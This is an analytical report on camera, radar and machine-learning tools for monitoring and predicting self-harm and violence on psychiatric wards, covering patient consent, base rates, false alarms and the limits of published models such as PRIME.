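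North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust, in the English Midlands, began a pilot on two wards in 2024. After six months, staff were very positive about physical monitoring, patients' sleep and less intrusive observation, according to the trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025). The trust had much less information from patients and carers, and planned to audit their views.

The North Staffordshire staff also said that cameras improved privacy because they no longer had to enter bedrooms for 15-minute checks. Under Essex policy, staff must make those checks in person, even at night, and use the camera only as an aid. A nurse at the door can see whether a patient is crying and ask what is wrong, but can't learn either from a pulse reading. Staying out of bedrooms lets patients sleep, but it may also reduce the contact that helps staff notice distress.

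Democracy for Sale reports that lawyers for bereaved families are also concerned that staff might leave the "digital eye" to watch patients. *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026) describes research in which both patients and nurses feared that video monitoring would damage their relationships and replace human care.

Saving staff time can be a benefit or a warning sign, depending on how staff use it. According to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, a report by Oxford Health said managers had approved the system's business case partly because of potential savings on staffing. The trust replied that the system had not replaced any care and had saved no money. NHS England says hospitals should never use such technology as a solution to low staffing.

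### Consent

Whether patients can refuse monitoring depends on where they are. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes practice at four trusts outside Essex.

| Trust | Use in mid-2026 | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards, including one installation due in June | Off until the patient agrees; clinicians can override a patient who lacks capacity if they judge it in the patient's best interests |
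| North East London | Seclusion rooms and places of safety (rooms for people in crisis, often brought in by police) | On by default in these rooms |
| East London | Seclusion areas only, on 13 wards | No standard process; a patient who objects needs clinicians' agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Not sought, though patients in the seclusion room could object |

The North East London trust had bedroom cameras on many of its wards until a review in July 2025 recommended removing them. The reviewers found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The trust later decided to keep the cameras in seclusion rooms and places of safety, where staff most need to check on someone from outside.

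Oxford Health has taken the opposite course, despite early problems. The trust twice suspended testing, and after its pilot it reported that the supplier needed to be more open. Feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, but the trust's later analysis of benefits was limited because it had lost access to some of its clinical systems.

Even a careful consent process leaves many patients without a real choice. North Staffordshire's two pilot wards had 66 admissions over four months. Of these patients, 24 consented, 40 lacked the capacity to decide, one refused, and one decision was not recorded. On the intensive care unit, 22 of the 23 patients with capacity agreed. They may have welcomed the camera or worried that refusing would count against them, a worry that nurses in the London wristband study expected patients to have.

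Stop Oxevision's *five arguments against surveillance systems in psychiatric settings* objects that some trusts have treated every patient as having agreed to surveillance on admission. The campaign group, whose members have been inpatients, says hundreds of freedom of information requests showed that some trusts fitted the cameras in every bedroom and told patients little about them.

NHS England responded to the controversy in February 2025 with eight principles for digital technology on psychiatric wards. Staff must ask for consent from anyone able to give it, and must never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. If a patient can't decide, staff should seek consent from someone with legal authority or follow a formal process to decide what is in the patient's best interests. Trusts should examine the evidence before buying a technology. If there is little good evidence,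 they should run an independently evaluated trial before any wider rollout. They should then keep measuring the effects on patients, particularly those with past trauma or paranoia.

NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles vague and unenforceable. It wanted NHS England to halt the technology and write binding safeguards. CQC's inspectors look at some of the same issues. CQC's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, also from August 2025, tells them to check that an individual care plan or risk assessment covers the camera and that staff understand what it is and isn't for.

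In April 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS in England, partly upheld a complaint by a former Essex inpatient known as Miss B. Williamson reports that the trust had failed to seek her consent, explain the system properly, turn the camera off when asked, or keep adequate records of how staff used it in her care. The ombudsman found that the monitoring had worsened her anxiety, vulnerability and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. According to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article on a website for doctors, the ombudsman's chief executive said the lack of transparency had also undermined Miss B's trust. The NHS trust apologised and said it was changing how it obtained consent.

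The finding concerns one patient and one trust. The ombudsman did not decide whether Oxevision prevents self-harm, or whether every hospital using it is breaking the law. But the failures in Miss B's case were basic, and other trusts could easily repeat them. A lawyer for Stop Oxevision argues that better consent forms won't be enough, because consent means little if a hospital has no good clinical reason to film someone.

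The company's head of patient safety acknowledged to the Lampard Inquiry that filming someone around the clock could be a very significant invasion of privacy. Britain's data protection regulator is investigating the company, and bereaved families have asked the inquiry to recommend that hospitals stop using the system in the meantime. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair said it would return to the subject in October (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). The inquiry won't finish until at least 2028, according to HSJ's *Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust*.

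### Teaching software to recognise self-harm

A system that recognised self-harm itself, instead of a long stay in the bathroom, could in principle raise far fewer alarms. *Benchmarking action recognition models for self-harm detection in studio and real-world datasets* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current video models can do this. The South Korean team filmed 1,120 staged clips in a studio and collected another 118 from real secure wards. The real clips included a wider range of self-harm than the staged ones, which simulated one kind.

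The best model, VideoMAEv2, had an F1 score of 0.65 on staged footage of actors it had not seen in training, and 0.61 on the real footage. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV in a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × PPV) / (sensitivity + PPV)

F1 is high only when sensitivity and PPV are both high. A model whose sensitivity and PPV are both 61% has an F1 of 0.61, and so does one with a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of about 46%. F1 does not count the uneventful clips that the model correctly left unflagged.

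F1 depends on the base rate because PPV does. If half the clips in a test set show self-harm, a program that flags every clip has a sensitivity of 100%, a PPV of 50% and an F1 of about 0.67, so a score of 0.61 or 0.65 on that set would be poor. The same score would be more impressive on a set with a smaller proportion of self-harm clips.

The next table shows how a hypothetical detector with 61% sensitivity and 61% specificity performs as self-harm becomes rarer. The last row assumes that the software classifies one minute of video at a time, each incident lasts one minute, and there are 0.94 incidents per 100 bed-days.

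| Share of clips showing self-harm | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 0.00065% (a ward, minute by minute) | 0.001% | 0.00002 |

The detector is equally good in every row. On the ward, it would produce about 560 false alarms per patient per day, or about 98,000 for each incident it caught. To keep both its sensitivity and PPV at 61% there, it could raise only one false alarm per patient every nine months.

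A real product could raise far fewer false alarms than this by waiting for several suspicious minutes in a row or by ignoring empty rooms. Its false-alarm rate would still need to be thousands of times lower than that of the detector in the table, and a test on a few hundred short clips is too small to show a rate that low.

Lee and colleagues emphasise the drop in score from staged to real footage. They attribute it to behaviour on real wards being more varied and often partly hidden from the camera. That is plausible, but with only 118 real clips, a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. The low score on staged footage is more concerning, because the actors performed similar movements in a controlled studio.

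### Radar and acted distress

Radar avoids some of the objections to filming. CQC's guide for inspectors says new systems will show staff a dot or a stick figure instead of a picture of the patient. Patients would still need to know about the monitoring and have a chance to refuse it, but nobody could use the system to watch them undress.

Tilbury, Arevalillo-Herráez and Ramzan (2026), in *A multimodal dataset of harmful simulated behaviours in high-risk clinical settings*, published radar recordings that other researchers can use to build such systems. They furnished a small test area in Scotland like a bedroom in a secure unit and fixed a radar device to the wall. The device sends out short radio pulses and measures how much energy returns from different distances, 300 times a second. Volunteers also wore sensors that recorded their heart activity, breathing and movement.

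The 23 volunteers each acted out twelve activities for 20 to 35 seconds each. Eight were ordinary, such as sitting at a desk, pacing, or having a staff member come in. The researchers labelled the other four harmful: agitated sitting, agitated pacing and two kinds of self-harm, which they chose after interviewing staff at a secure unit. Each volunteer acted out all twelve twice, the second time after eight minutes on an exercise bike, so that the recordings would include faster heart rates. Five came back for another session, which brought the total to roughly nine hours.

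The researchers plotted the signals and found by eye that each activity produced a similar pattern in different people, but they did not report how accurately a model could recognise the activities. The visual comparison is a reasonable first check on the quality of the recordings, and the dataset could help engineers test whether radar can distinguish pacing from sitting, or measure breathing while someone moves.

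The recordings by Tilbury and colleagues can't help anyone predict self-harm. A computer program chose the order of the activities at random, and a researcher told each volunteer when to change, so nothing in the minutes before an act of simulated self-harm could have led up to it. The volunteers' hearts were beating faster because they had been cycling, and they felt none of the fear, anger or despair that a patient might feel. Tilbury and colleagues warn that real behaviour may differ from their recordings, especially in heart activity and breathing.

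Acted data is also a weak guide to detection. The researchers asked volunteers to exaggerate their agitation, which would make it easier to spot. A patient may instead turn away from the device or stay very still under a blanket. The ordinary activities leave out most of what people do in a bedroom, such as dancing, praying, exercising or scratching an itch, and any of these might set off a false alarm. A third of the activities were "harmful", so the recordings have the same base-rate problem as a balanced set of video clips.

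Training the software to label agitated pacing as harmful could also cause problems. Such pacing may be a sign of distress, but it harms nobody, and some patients pace to calm down. The software's alerts might lead staff to interrupt them.

Researchers could measure false alarms on a real ward without waiting for anyone to get hurt. With patients' consent, they could run a detector silently in 20 occupied bedrooms for a week while staff carried on with their usual checks. This would yield 140 patient-days of ordinary behaviour. If the software raised one false alarm per patient per day, they would have about 140 false alarms to study.

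## Predicting self-harm from inpatients' daily reports

Some psychiatric hospitals ask every patient the same few questions every day, and researchers now use the answers to forecast self-harm. Staff have to ask because cameras can't show how a patient feels.

*Dynamic prediction of inpatient self-harm and suicide attempts using machine learning* (Kyron, McCullough and colleagues, 2025) used daily reports from 17,508 inpatients. Their average age was 41, and 71% were women. Each day, machine-learning models predicted whether a patient would self-harm in the next seven days. Some models used only fixed information collected at admission, and others also used the patient's reports up to that day.

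In one earlier study by the same group, covering 3,690 admissions, patients reported their distress, how they were getting on with other people, and their wish to live and to die. Another, *Daily prediction of inpatient suicide attempts using routinely collected theory-driven data* by Kyron, Hooke and colleagues, examined 110 people who attempted suicide in hospital and also used ratings of suicidal thoughts and of positive and negative mood.

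### Forecasts that go out of date

In the abstract of the 2025 study, Kyron and colleagues write that all their models did well at detecting self-harm, but they give no base rate, sensitivity, specificity or PPV. Models that relied on admission data produced many more false alarms as the stay went on, and their accuracy tended to fall, while models that used each day's answers performed consistently.

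A likely reason is that admission data doesn't reflect how patients change during their stay. Someone who arrives in crisis after a recent suicide attempt may be much better three weeks later, but a model that uses only admission data will keep flagging them.

The base rate probably changes too. In the 2012 British study, one in ten patients harmed themselves within two weeks of admission, or about 5% a week. If the rate later fell to 1% a week, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a PPV of about 17% in the first week and about 4% later, even though it distinguished between patients just as well. To maintain its PPV, a model has to stop flagging patients who are recovering, and it needs new information to do that.

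Discharge may add to the problem. If patients with a troubling history stay longer, they make up more of the ward as the weeks pass, and a fixed model will flag a growing share of patients.

The Oxford violence study found little benefit from using changeable factors to predict violence, but inpatients' daily answers can track their recovery or decline much more closely than the study's assessments did.

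A seven-day horizon makes it harder to tell from the results how much work the flags would create for nurses. If a patient self-harms on day ten, every daily flag from day three to day nine counts as correct, so one incident can produce seven correct flags. Likewise, if the model wrongly flags a patient every day for three weeks, that counts as 21 false alarms. As with the wristbands, a ward would need to know how many separate runs of flags were right, as well as how many individual forecasts were. Nurses also can't tell from a flag which of the seven days to worry about.

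We can't assume the models would work as well in secure units. Most of the patients in the study were women, whereas nine in ten residents at Kofoedsminde were men. Detained patients also have more to lose by answering honestly.

### What patients keep to themselves

Self-harm often happens in private, whereas violence is usually witnessed and often follows noticeable behaviour such as shouting or pacing. A patient may feel desperate without looking agitated, and may hide an injury afterwards.

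Hidden injuries affect patients' care and also make the data less accurate. If a model correctly flags someone whose self-harm nobody discovers, the prediction is counted as a false alarm. Staff also find more self-harm among the patients they watch most closely, so a model trained on incident reports may partly learn to predict which patients staff watch.

Patients may also hide their intentions. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance published in April 2025, warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and that fear of being sent to hospital often stops them from speaking. Inpatients may instead fear being watched by a nurse all night, losing leave or being discharged later. In one study of patients who died by suicide on an inpatient unit, 78% had denied suicidal thoughts the last time they spoke to staff about them.

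This creates a problem for any tool that relies on questionnaires. If patients notice that rating their suicidal thoughts at 8 out of 10 leads to constant observation and a 3 doesn't, some will start to answer 3. The model was trained on ratings that patients gave freely, so it can't detect that the meaning of the ratings has changed.

On the hypothetical ward in the first section, a tool caught 8 of 10 events and raised 198 false alarms. If half of the patients it would have caught play down their answers, they avoid the restrictions placed on patients who answer truthfully. The tool then catches 4 events and misses 6, and its PPV falls from about 4% to 2%.

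A patient could honestly give a low answer on a morning questionnaire and still be in danger that afternoon. NHS England notes evidence that many people who act on suicidal or self-harm impulses had no plan to do so even minutes beforehand.

Models can use nurses' observations instead of depending on what patients disclose. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, a 2026 study of inpatients with schizophrenia, combined clinical history at admission with repeated nursing observations. Its model had an AUC of 0.90 on patients held back for testing. Four factors at admission were independently associated with self-harm: earlier self-harm or suicide attempts, younger age, hopelessness or depression, and more education.

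That AUC covers the whole admission, like the Modena checklist result, so it doesn't show whether nurses would know which day to act. The researchers also emphasise that the model was rarely wrong about patients it left unflagged, but that is easy when most patients never have an incident, as the Danish checklist showed.

### The official position in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NG225, tells professionals not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can leave hospital. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

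NICE's committee concluded that these tools are inaccurate and that using their scores to ration care could cause distress and further self-harm. It also objected that risk categories make risk look fixed when it changes.

NHS England's guidance goes further and calls static risk categories "unacceptable". It covers inpatient and community care, and HSSIB and the Royal College of Psychiatrists have endorsed it. The guidance deals with suicide and says that staff need different principles and processes for other risks, including harm to others, so it doesn't forbid violence checklists.

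The guidance relies heavily on one statistic. Among people in the UK who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, staff had rated four in five as at low or no risk at their last contact. A family told that their relative was "low risk" has good reason to be angry.

The statistic alone doesn't show that the ratings contain no information, though. If staff rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, four times their share of patients. If staff rated 80% of patients that way, the ratings would give no information about risk. Staff may also have prevented some deaths among the people they rated as high risk. But even if the ratings are informative, a service that gave extra help only to the high-risk group would give none to four-fifths of the people who died.

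### What the meta-analyses found

Better evidence comes from studies that followed people with both high and low scores. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled the results of risk scales and similar tools. Only 5.5% of people classed as high risk later died by suicide. The positive predictive value (PPV) for self-harm was 26.3% overall, 26.8% for psychiatric inpatients and 16.1% in high-quality studies. Carter and colleagues concluded that no high-risk category was clinically useful.

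Machine learning has not clearly improved on this. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The table gives the results from cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people to see who comes to harm. The PPVs assume the one-year base rates shown.

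| Outcome | Base rate | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.7% | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | 2.1% | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | 1.6% | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died, and at least five in six flags were wrong. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older scales and not accurate enough to decide who gets help.

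Some papers report much better results because of how researchers chose their patients. In case-control studies, researchers select a group of people who self-harmed and a comparison group who did not. Their pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82%, compared with 46% in cohort studies. Many case-control studies also use groups of equal size, which sets the base rate at 50% and gives a PPV much higher than hospitals would see in practice. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

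Few of the studies dealt with anything like a daily forecast on a ward. A British model for 6,031 inpatients aged 18 to 30 came closest to covering ordinary admissions. Its sensitivity and specificity were both a little over 70%, and its positive predictive value was about 11%.

A high PPV is harder to reach over a shorter period because fewer people self-harm in that time. About 6.5% of people self-harm in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, and about 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. Spittal and colleagues consider an algorithm that is 20 times as likely to flag people who go on to self-harm as people who don't, roughly twice the ratio they found. Its PPV would be 58% over the year and 30% over four weeks.

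This evidence may apply only partly to Kyron's model. The data in the meta-analysis came mostly from health records, insurance claims and registries, which lack information that daily answers contain, and the stated prediction periods ranged from 30 days to more than a year. Kyron's findings also support NICE's objection to fixed categories, since only the models that never changed got worse. A forecast that changes every morning avoids that problem.

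A tool that predicts self-harm from daily reports still has to produce few enough false alarms, and the NICE recommendations make no exception for tools that are new or update daily. Some researchers have criticised the evidence review behind the guideline and want future versions to consider better studies. To change the recommendation, those studies would have to report how many of a tool's flags were wrong.

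### Harvard's smartphone surveys

*Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (FAS Current, September 2026), from Harvard University's own news service, describes a study of more than 600 people at high risk, led by the psychologist Matthew Nock. His team predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, and 87% of "suicide-related events", which include hospital admissions to prevent an attempt. This looks like the strongest challenge yet to the view that nobody can predict suicide attempts. The paper was due to appear in the October issue of the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science*.

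The participants were adults who had received emergency psychiatric treatment and young people aged 12 to 19 who had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. As soon as they left care, an app began sending them six optional surveys a day for three months, then one a day for another three. Each survey had 20 questions, answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 10. Three were about suicidal thinking: the urge, the intent and the ability to resist. The other 17 were about how people felt, for example trapped, hopeless, angry or energetic. The team also used the time people took to start and finish each survey.

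A sensitivity of 75% is well above the 46% in the cohort studies of self-harm. But the university's account gives no specificity, PPV or number of false alarms. Without one of these, we can't judge whether the forecasts are useful, because a program that flagged every patient every week would predict 100% of attempts.

The next table shows how much the results depend on the missing figure. It assumes that 600 people are under observation and that 1% of them attempt suicide in a given week. The model would catch four or five of those six attempts.

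| Specificity | False alarms per week | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 119 | 4% |
| 90% | 59 | 7% |
| 95% | 30 | 13% |
| 99% | 6 | 43% |

The 1% is a guess, but a reasonable one for people at such high risk. The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* describes a study of more than 1,000 adults who were suicidal or had injured themselves. Close to 10% of them attempted suicide within about four weeks. At that rate, roughly 2.5% a week, the model's PPV would be 16% at 90% specificity and 66% at 99% specificity.

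"A week in advance" also needs qualifying, because the team's predictions covered the whole week before an attempt and could include a warning given that same morning.

The 87% is harder to interpret than the 75% because the study alerted staff when someone reported high suicidal intent, so that they could intervene. If an alert led to a hospital admission, that admission might count as a correct prediction, even though the answers used to make the prediction had also caused the admission. As with the checklists, an alert that helped prevent an attempt would look like a false alarm.

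Agitation predicted attempts much more strongly than depression did. Each extra point on the 0-to-10 agitation scale raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%. Compounded over the whole scale, that nearly triples the likelihood, which would raise a weekly risk of 1% to just under 3%. Nurses should ask about agitation, but a high score alone would still usually be a false alarm.

The earlier study of more than 1,000 adults found that predicting over days or weeks instead of years did not by itself improve accuracy, even when the predictions used warning signs such as agitation, insomnia and hopelessness. Participants answered a large set of questions at the start and again 3, 14 and 28 days later. The Harvard study may have had a better result because it surveyed people more often. Daily answers also seem to have helped in Kyron's study.

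But frequent surveys are useful only if people answer them. Nearly 500 participants completed at least one full survey, and together they answered more than 77,000, or about 155 each. That is roughly a quarter of the surveys the app would have sent each person over six months. *Smartphone based text obtained via passive sensing*, a 2025 paper on monitoring people's phone messages, notes that people answer fewer surveys in a crisis and that risk can escalate within minutes. Nock's use of response times is a sensible attempt to learn from hesitation, but it can't help much with somebody who has stopped responding.

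The study doesn't directly apply to detained inpatients, because none of its participants were in hospital when the surveys began. They were living at home, with their own phones and ordinary access to dangerous objects. Patients in secure units live under observation, staff have removed many such objects, and many units restrict phones. Above all, the people who see a detained patient's answers can also decide whether that patient is allowed outside, so the patient may have a reason to hide thoughts of self-harm.

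Related research surveyed 83 adults several times a day during their stay on a psychiatric unit at Massachusetts General Hospital, but the aim was to predict suicide attempts after discharge.

The Harvard result is a reason to test frequent questions on wards and report the false alarms, but not yet to overturn guidance based largely on how often high-risk labels are wrong.

### A reason to talk, or a substitute for talking

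A false alarm does little damage if it leads only to a conversation. According to NHS England's guidance, talking openly about suicide doesn't plant the idea and often brings relief. *Using digital monitoring alongside psychosocial interventions in patients who self-harm* describes a service in which patients recorded their mood, suicidal thoughts and self-harm digitally while they received supportive therapy. Most of the patients and clinicians found this useful, and the service made it part of routine care. This shows that some patients are willing to report how they feel when the answers feed into their own treatment, but not whether their reports can predict self-harm.

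A British trial tried to bring this approach to inpatient wards. According to its entry in the ISRCTN clinical trials register, *Exploring a new approach to preventing self-harm in psychiatric inpatient hospitals* (2024), patients on wards in two NHS trusts would answer daily questions about their wellbeing, their distress and how often they had suicidal thoughts. They would fill in a booklet during a one-to-one session with a staff member, who would plot the scores on a chart. A high-risk score would prompt staff to carry out their usual risk assessment. The trial's lead researcher, Jaime Delgadillo, is also one of Kyron's co-authors.

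Some patients may be less candid with a nurse than with a screen, but giving their reports to a nurse guarantees that somebody talks to them every day, whatever their score.

The trial could not have shown whether this prevents self-harm, because it planned to recruit only 24 participants and its main measure was how confident staff felt about assessing risk. It excluded patients who were in seclusion, lacked the capacity to consent or were not fluent in English, which would rule out many of the people staff know least about. It also excluded agency staff, although some wards rely heavily on them. The trial finished in August 2024, but its register entry, last updated in March 2026, lists no results.

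The argument against scores is that they take attention away from the person. NHS England describes a "tick-box culture" of forms that predict nothing. One parent who advised on the guidance said that their son's assessment consisted of three crude questions, and that staff rated him low risk the day before he took his own life. An algorithm might use better questions, but a busy nurse could still take a low score as a reason to move on to the next patient.

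NHS England wants staff and patients to replace risk scores with a safety formulation, a shared account of what makes it hard for the person to stay safe, what makes things worse and what helps. Its example is a man called Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. He is close to his brother, and exercise helps. A nurse who knows this can ask whether he has a migraine, suggest a walk or help him ring his brother. The nurse would not know to do these things if given only his risk of self-harm that week, say 9%.

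Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for whatever is raising their risk, and aftercare shown to work, whether or not an algorithm would flag them.

A forecast therefore adds little on a well-staffed ward. When a ward is short-staffed, nurses already have to choose whom to see first, and a patient's worsening answers are a better basis for that choice than how much noise the patient is making. But a quiet patient who answers "fine" every morning could then be seen last every day. A ward that used the forecasts would need to guarantee each patient a minimum amount of time with staff and use flags only to add to it.

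Nurses may also not need the forecast. If a patient's rating of their suicidal thoughts jumps from 2 to 8 overnight, anyone reading the chart can see it. Kyron's comparison shows that daily answers add useful information to admission data, but not that a model predicts self-harm from those answers better than a nurse would. Researchers could test this in a trial by giving the charts to staff on every ward and adding the model's forecast on half the wards.

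## Forecasts from hospital records: the PRIME model in Ontario

Even without surveying patients daily, hospitals record each day how they slept and ate, what medication they took and whether anything went wrong. A team in Ontario used such records to build PRIME (Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events), a neural network that forecasts whether a patient will self-harm, become violent or have a similar crisis in the next 24 hours. Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*.

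The records come from Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care, which runs a high-security forensic programme as well as ordinary psychiatric wards. It has 315 beds, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025). The data cover 403,098 patient-days between January 2020 and August 2024. The paper reports 4,651 patients, but that is the sum of 3,751 people from 2020 to 2023 and 900 from 2024, so it seems to count patients twice if they were in hospital in both periods.

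PRIME had at least one predecessor, although Dolatabadi and colleagues call it the first of its kind in psychiatry. *RNN-BOF* (Quinn, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) had already described a similar type of network for forecasting aggression by inpatients in Australia.

### How PRIME makes a forecast

The software divides each stay into 24-hour blocks and summarises each block in 40 inputs, including diagnoses, medication, nurses' assessments and vital signs. It averages measurements such as pulse. It scores ratings by severity and adds up the scores over the day, so three mild ratings can give the same total as one severe rating. A patient may also get a higher total just because nurses assess them more often.

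PRIME is a recurrent neural network, which processes up to seven days of records in order and carries information forward from one day to the next. Its specific type, long short-term memory (LSTM), stores this information as a set of numbers and updates them after each day:

new memory = (share kept × old memory) + (share admitted × new information)

Both shares lie between 0 and 1. The network calculates them from the day's records and its previous state, using weights learned in training. If a patient refused medication on Monday, the network can keep that information and use it in Thursday's forecast, or gradually discard it.

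An attention step then gives each day a weight, and the forecast depends on the weighted average of the network's state across all the days. A very disturbed night four days ago can therefore count heavily even if the patient has been calm since. In tests on the 2020–2023 data, this step made almost no difference. For patients left out of training, the AUC was 0.87 with or without it. For a later year, it was 0.85 with the step and 0.84 without it.

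In training, PRIME's network received the true record of whether an incident had happened on each earlier day, but in use it receives its own forecast for the previous 24 hours instead. If it gave a patient a 10% risk on Monday and the patient attacked someone that evening, Tuesday's forecast would use the 10% as an input, not the attack, so one error could lead to another.

Dolatabadi and colleagues say this design allows forecasts even without recent incident data, which could help if incident reports reach the system late. But nurses usually know by morning what happened the day before, and a hospital could probably improve the forecasts by adding those incidents to the system.

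### Results for 2024

After choosing the design, the researchers trained PRIME on all the data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on records from 1 January to 19 August 2024. The test records covered 48,313 patient-days and 2,106 events, a base rate of about 4.4%. That is roughly five times the rate of severe incidents at Kofoedsminde, partly because PRIME's outcome includes many kinds of event. This breadth also means that staff can't tell from a flag whether a patient is likely to harm themselves or someone else.

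*Advancing Psychiatric Safety with PRIME* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, described this test as prospective. The published version calls the study retrospective, which is more accurate because the researchers ran the model on existing records and no clinician acted on its forecasts.

The paper gives the AUC as 0.81 in some places and 0.83 in others. The abstract omits the sensitivity, which was only 0.30. At that sensitivity, PRIME flagged about 630 of the 2,106 events beforehand and missed about 1,470. The 0.30 may be wrong, because the paper also reports a sensitivity of 0.34 both for heterosexual patients and for everyone else. If both figures are right, the overall sensitivity should also be 0.34, and PRIME would have missed about 1,390 events, or two-thirds of them.

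During model selection, the sensitivity had been about 0.75. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The AUC fell much less, from 0.85–0.87 to 0.81–0.83, so the final model could still rank patient-days almost as well, but far fewer of the days with events scored above the threshold. Retraining a network can shift all its scores, so a threshold that worked for one version may be too high for the next. Feeding forecasts back into the model could also have contributed, if the earlier tests used the true incident history.

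The main paper doesn't report PPV or specificity, so the table shows estimates of both, which again assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width. The ranges reflect the two AUC values. The bottom row shows what might happen if Waypoint lowered the threshold enough to restore the earlier sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Flags per day, all patients | Events missed, out of 2,106 |
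|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96–97% | 26–31% | 9–10 | about 1,470 |
| 75% | 71–75% | 11–12% | 57–64 | about 530 |

The records cover about 208 patients a day, so nine or ten flags would be manageable. If the estimate is right, more than a quarter of them would be correct, compared with about one in twenty for the checklists at Kofoedsminde and in Toronto. Much of that advantage comes from the higher base rate. At Kofoedsminde's base rate, PRIME's PPV would be about 7% or 8%.

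### The claim of strong calibration

Dolatabadi and colleagues say PRIME's probabilities closely match the frequencies observed, and cite a Brier score of 0.036 as evidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 and no event as 0:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

If a model estimates a patient's risk at 20% and an event follows, the forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If no event follows, it scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, so 0.036 looks excellent.

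But any forecast of a rare event can get a low score. Hoessly (2025) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that predicting the base rate p for everyone scores p − p². For PRIME's test data, that is 0.0436 − 0.0019, or about 0.042. PRIME's score was about 14% better. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* calls this kind of comparison with a naive forecast a Brier skill score.

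Even the 14% may be too high. The paper gives the number of events but not the number of patient-days with an event, which could be lower because one patient can have several events in a day. If the 2,106 events fell on 1,840 patient-days, the base rate would be 3.8%, the naive score would be about 0.037, and PRIME would have almost no advantage.

Hoessly points out that a low Brier score doesn't show good calibration either. A program that gave every patient a 0% risk every day would score about 0.044 on these data, although its probabilities would be wrong for every event. Hoessly also warns that a score close to the naive one doesn't prove a model is useless, because even perfect forecasts score close to it when patients' true risks are similar.

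The calibration curve is better evidence. The researchers sorted forecasts into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and report that the average forecast in each band was close to the share of patient-days on which an event followed. But the base rate was 4.4%, so most patient-days probably fell in the lowest band, and the agreement in the higher bands, which matter most for flags, may depend on relatively few cases.

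### An uneven comparison with the checklist

PRIME's AUC was 0.20 higher than that of the DASA, the seven-item aggression checklist that Waypoint already uses. The researchers had reduced the DASA's scores, which run from 0 to 7, to two categories, no risk (0 or 1) and at risk (2 or more). A nurse's score of 7 therefore counted the same as a score of 2, whereas they used PRIME's full range of probabilities.

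Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that AUC can mislead when a test gives only a yes or a no. Such a test has a single threshold, and most software then calculates the AUC in a way that reduces to an average:

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

In *ROC plot and AUC with binary classifiers*, Mbizvo and Larner (2021) compared several screening tests for cognitive problems and found that splitting a scale into two categories can make its AUC too low. The DASA's AUC was probably too low for the same reason.

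If we also treat PRIME as a two-way split, flagged or not flagged, its sensitivity of 0.30 gives an AUC of at most (0.30 + 1) / 2 = 0.65, even with no false alarms. That is at most 0.04 above the DASA's 0.61, down from a gap of 0.20. PRIME might still do better in a comparison of both full scales, because its high threshold limits its score here just as the two-way split limits the DASA's.

The researchers also tested the DASA on self-harm and other events it was not designed to predict, which they say probably explains its low result. When Moscovici and colleagues tested the DASA on violence in Toronto, its AUC was 0.73. A fair comparison would use the full DASA score, count only aggression, and test both tools on the same patient-days.

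In a more informative analysis, the researchers divided patients into 63 groups, so that everyone in a group had the same number of incidents in the training data and the same number in 2024. Within a group, the number of earlier incidents therefore could not improve a model's predictions. PRIME did better than the DASA in 40 of the groups, which is a real but much less striking advantage. Some of the groups were probably very small.

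### Simpler models that scored near chance

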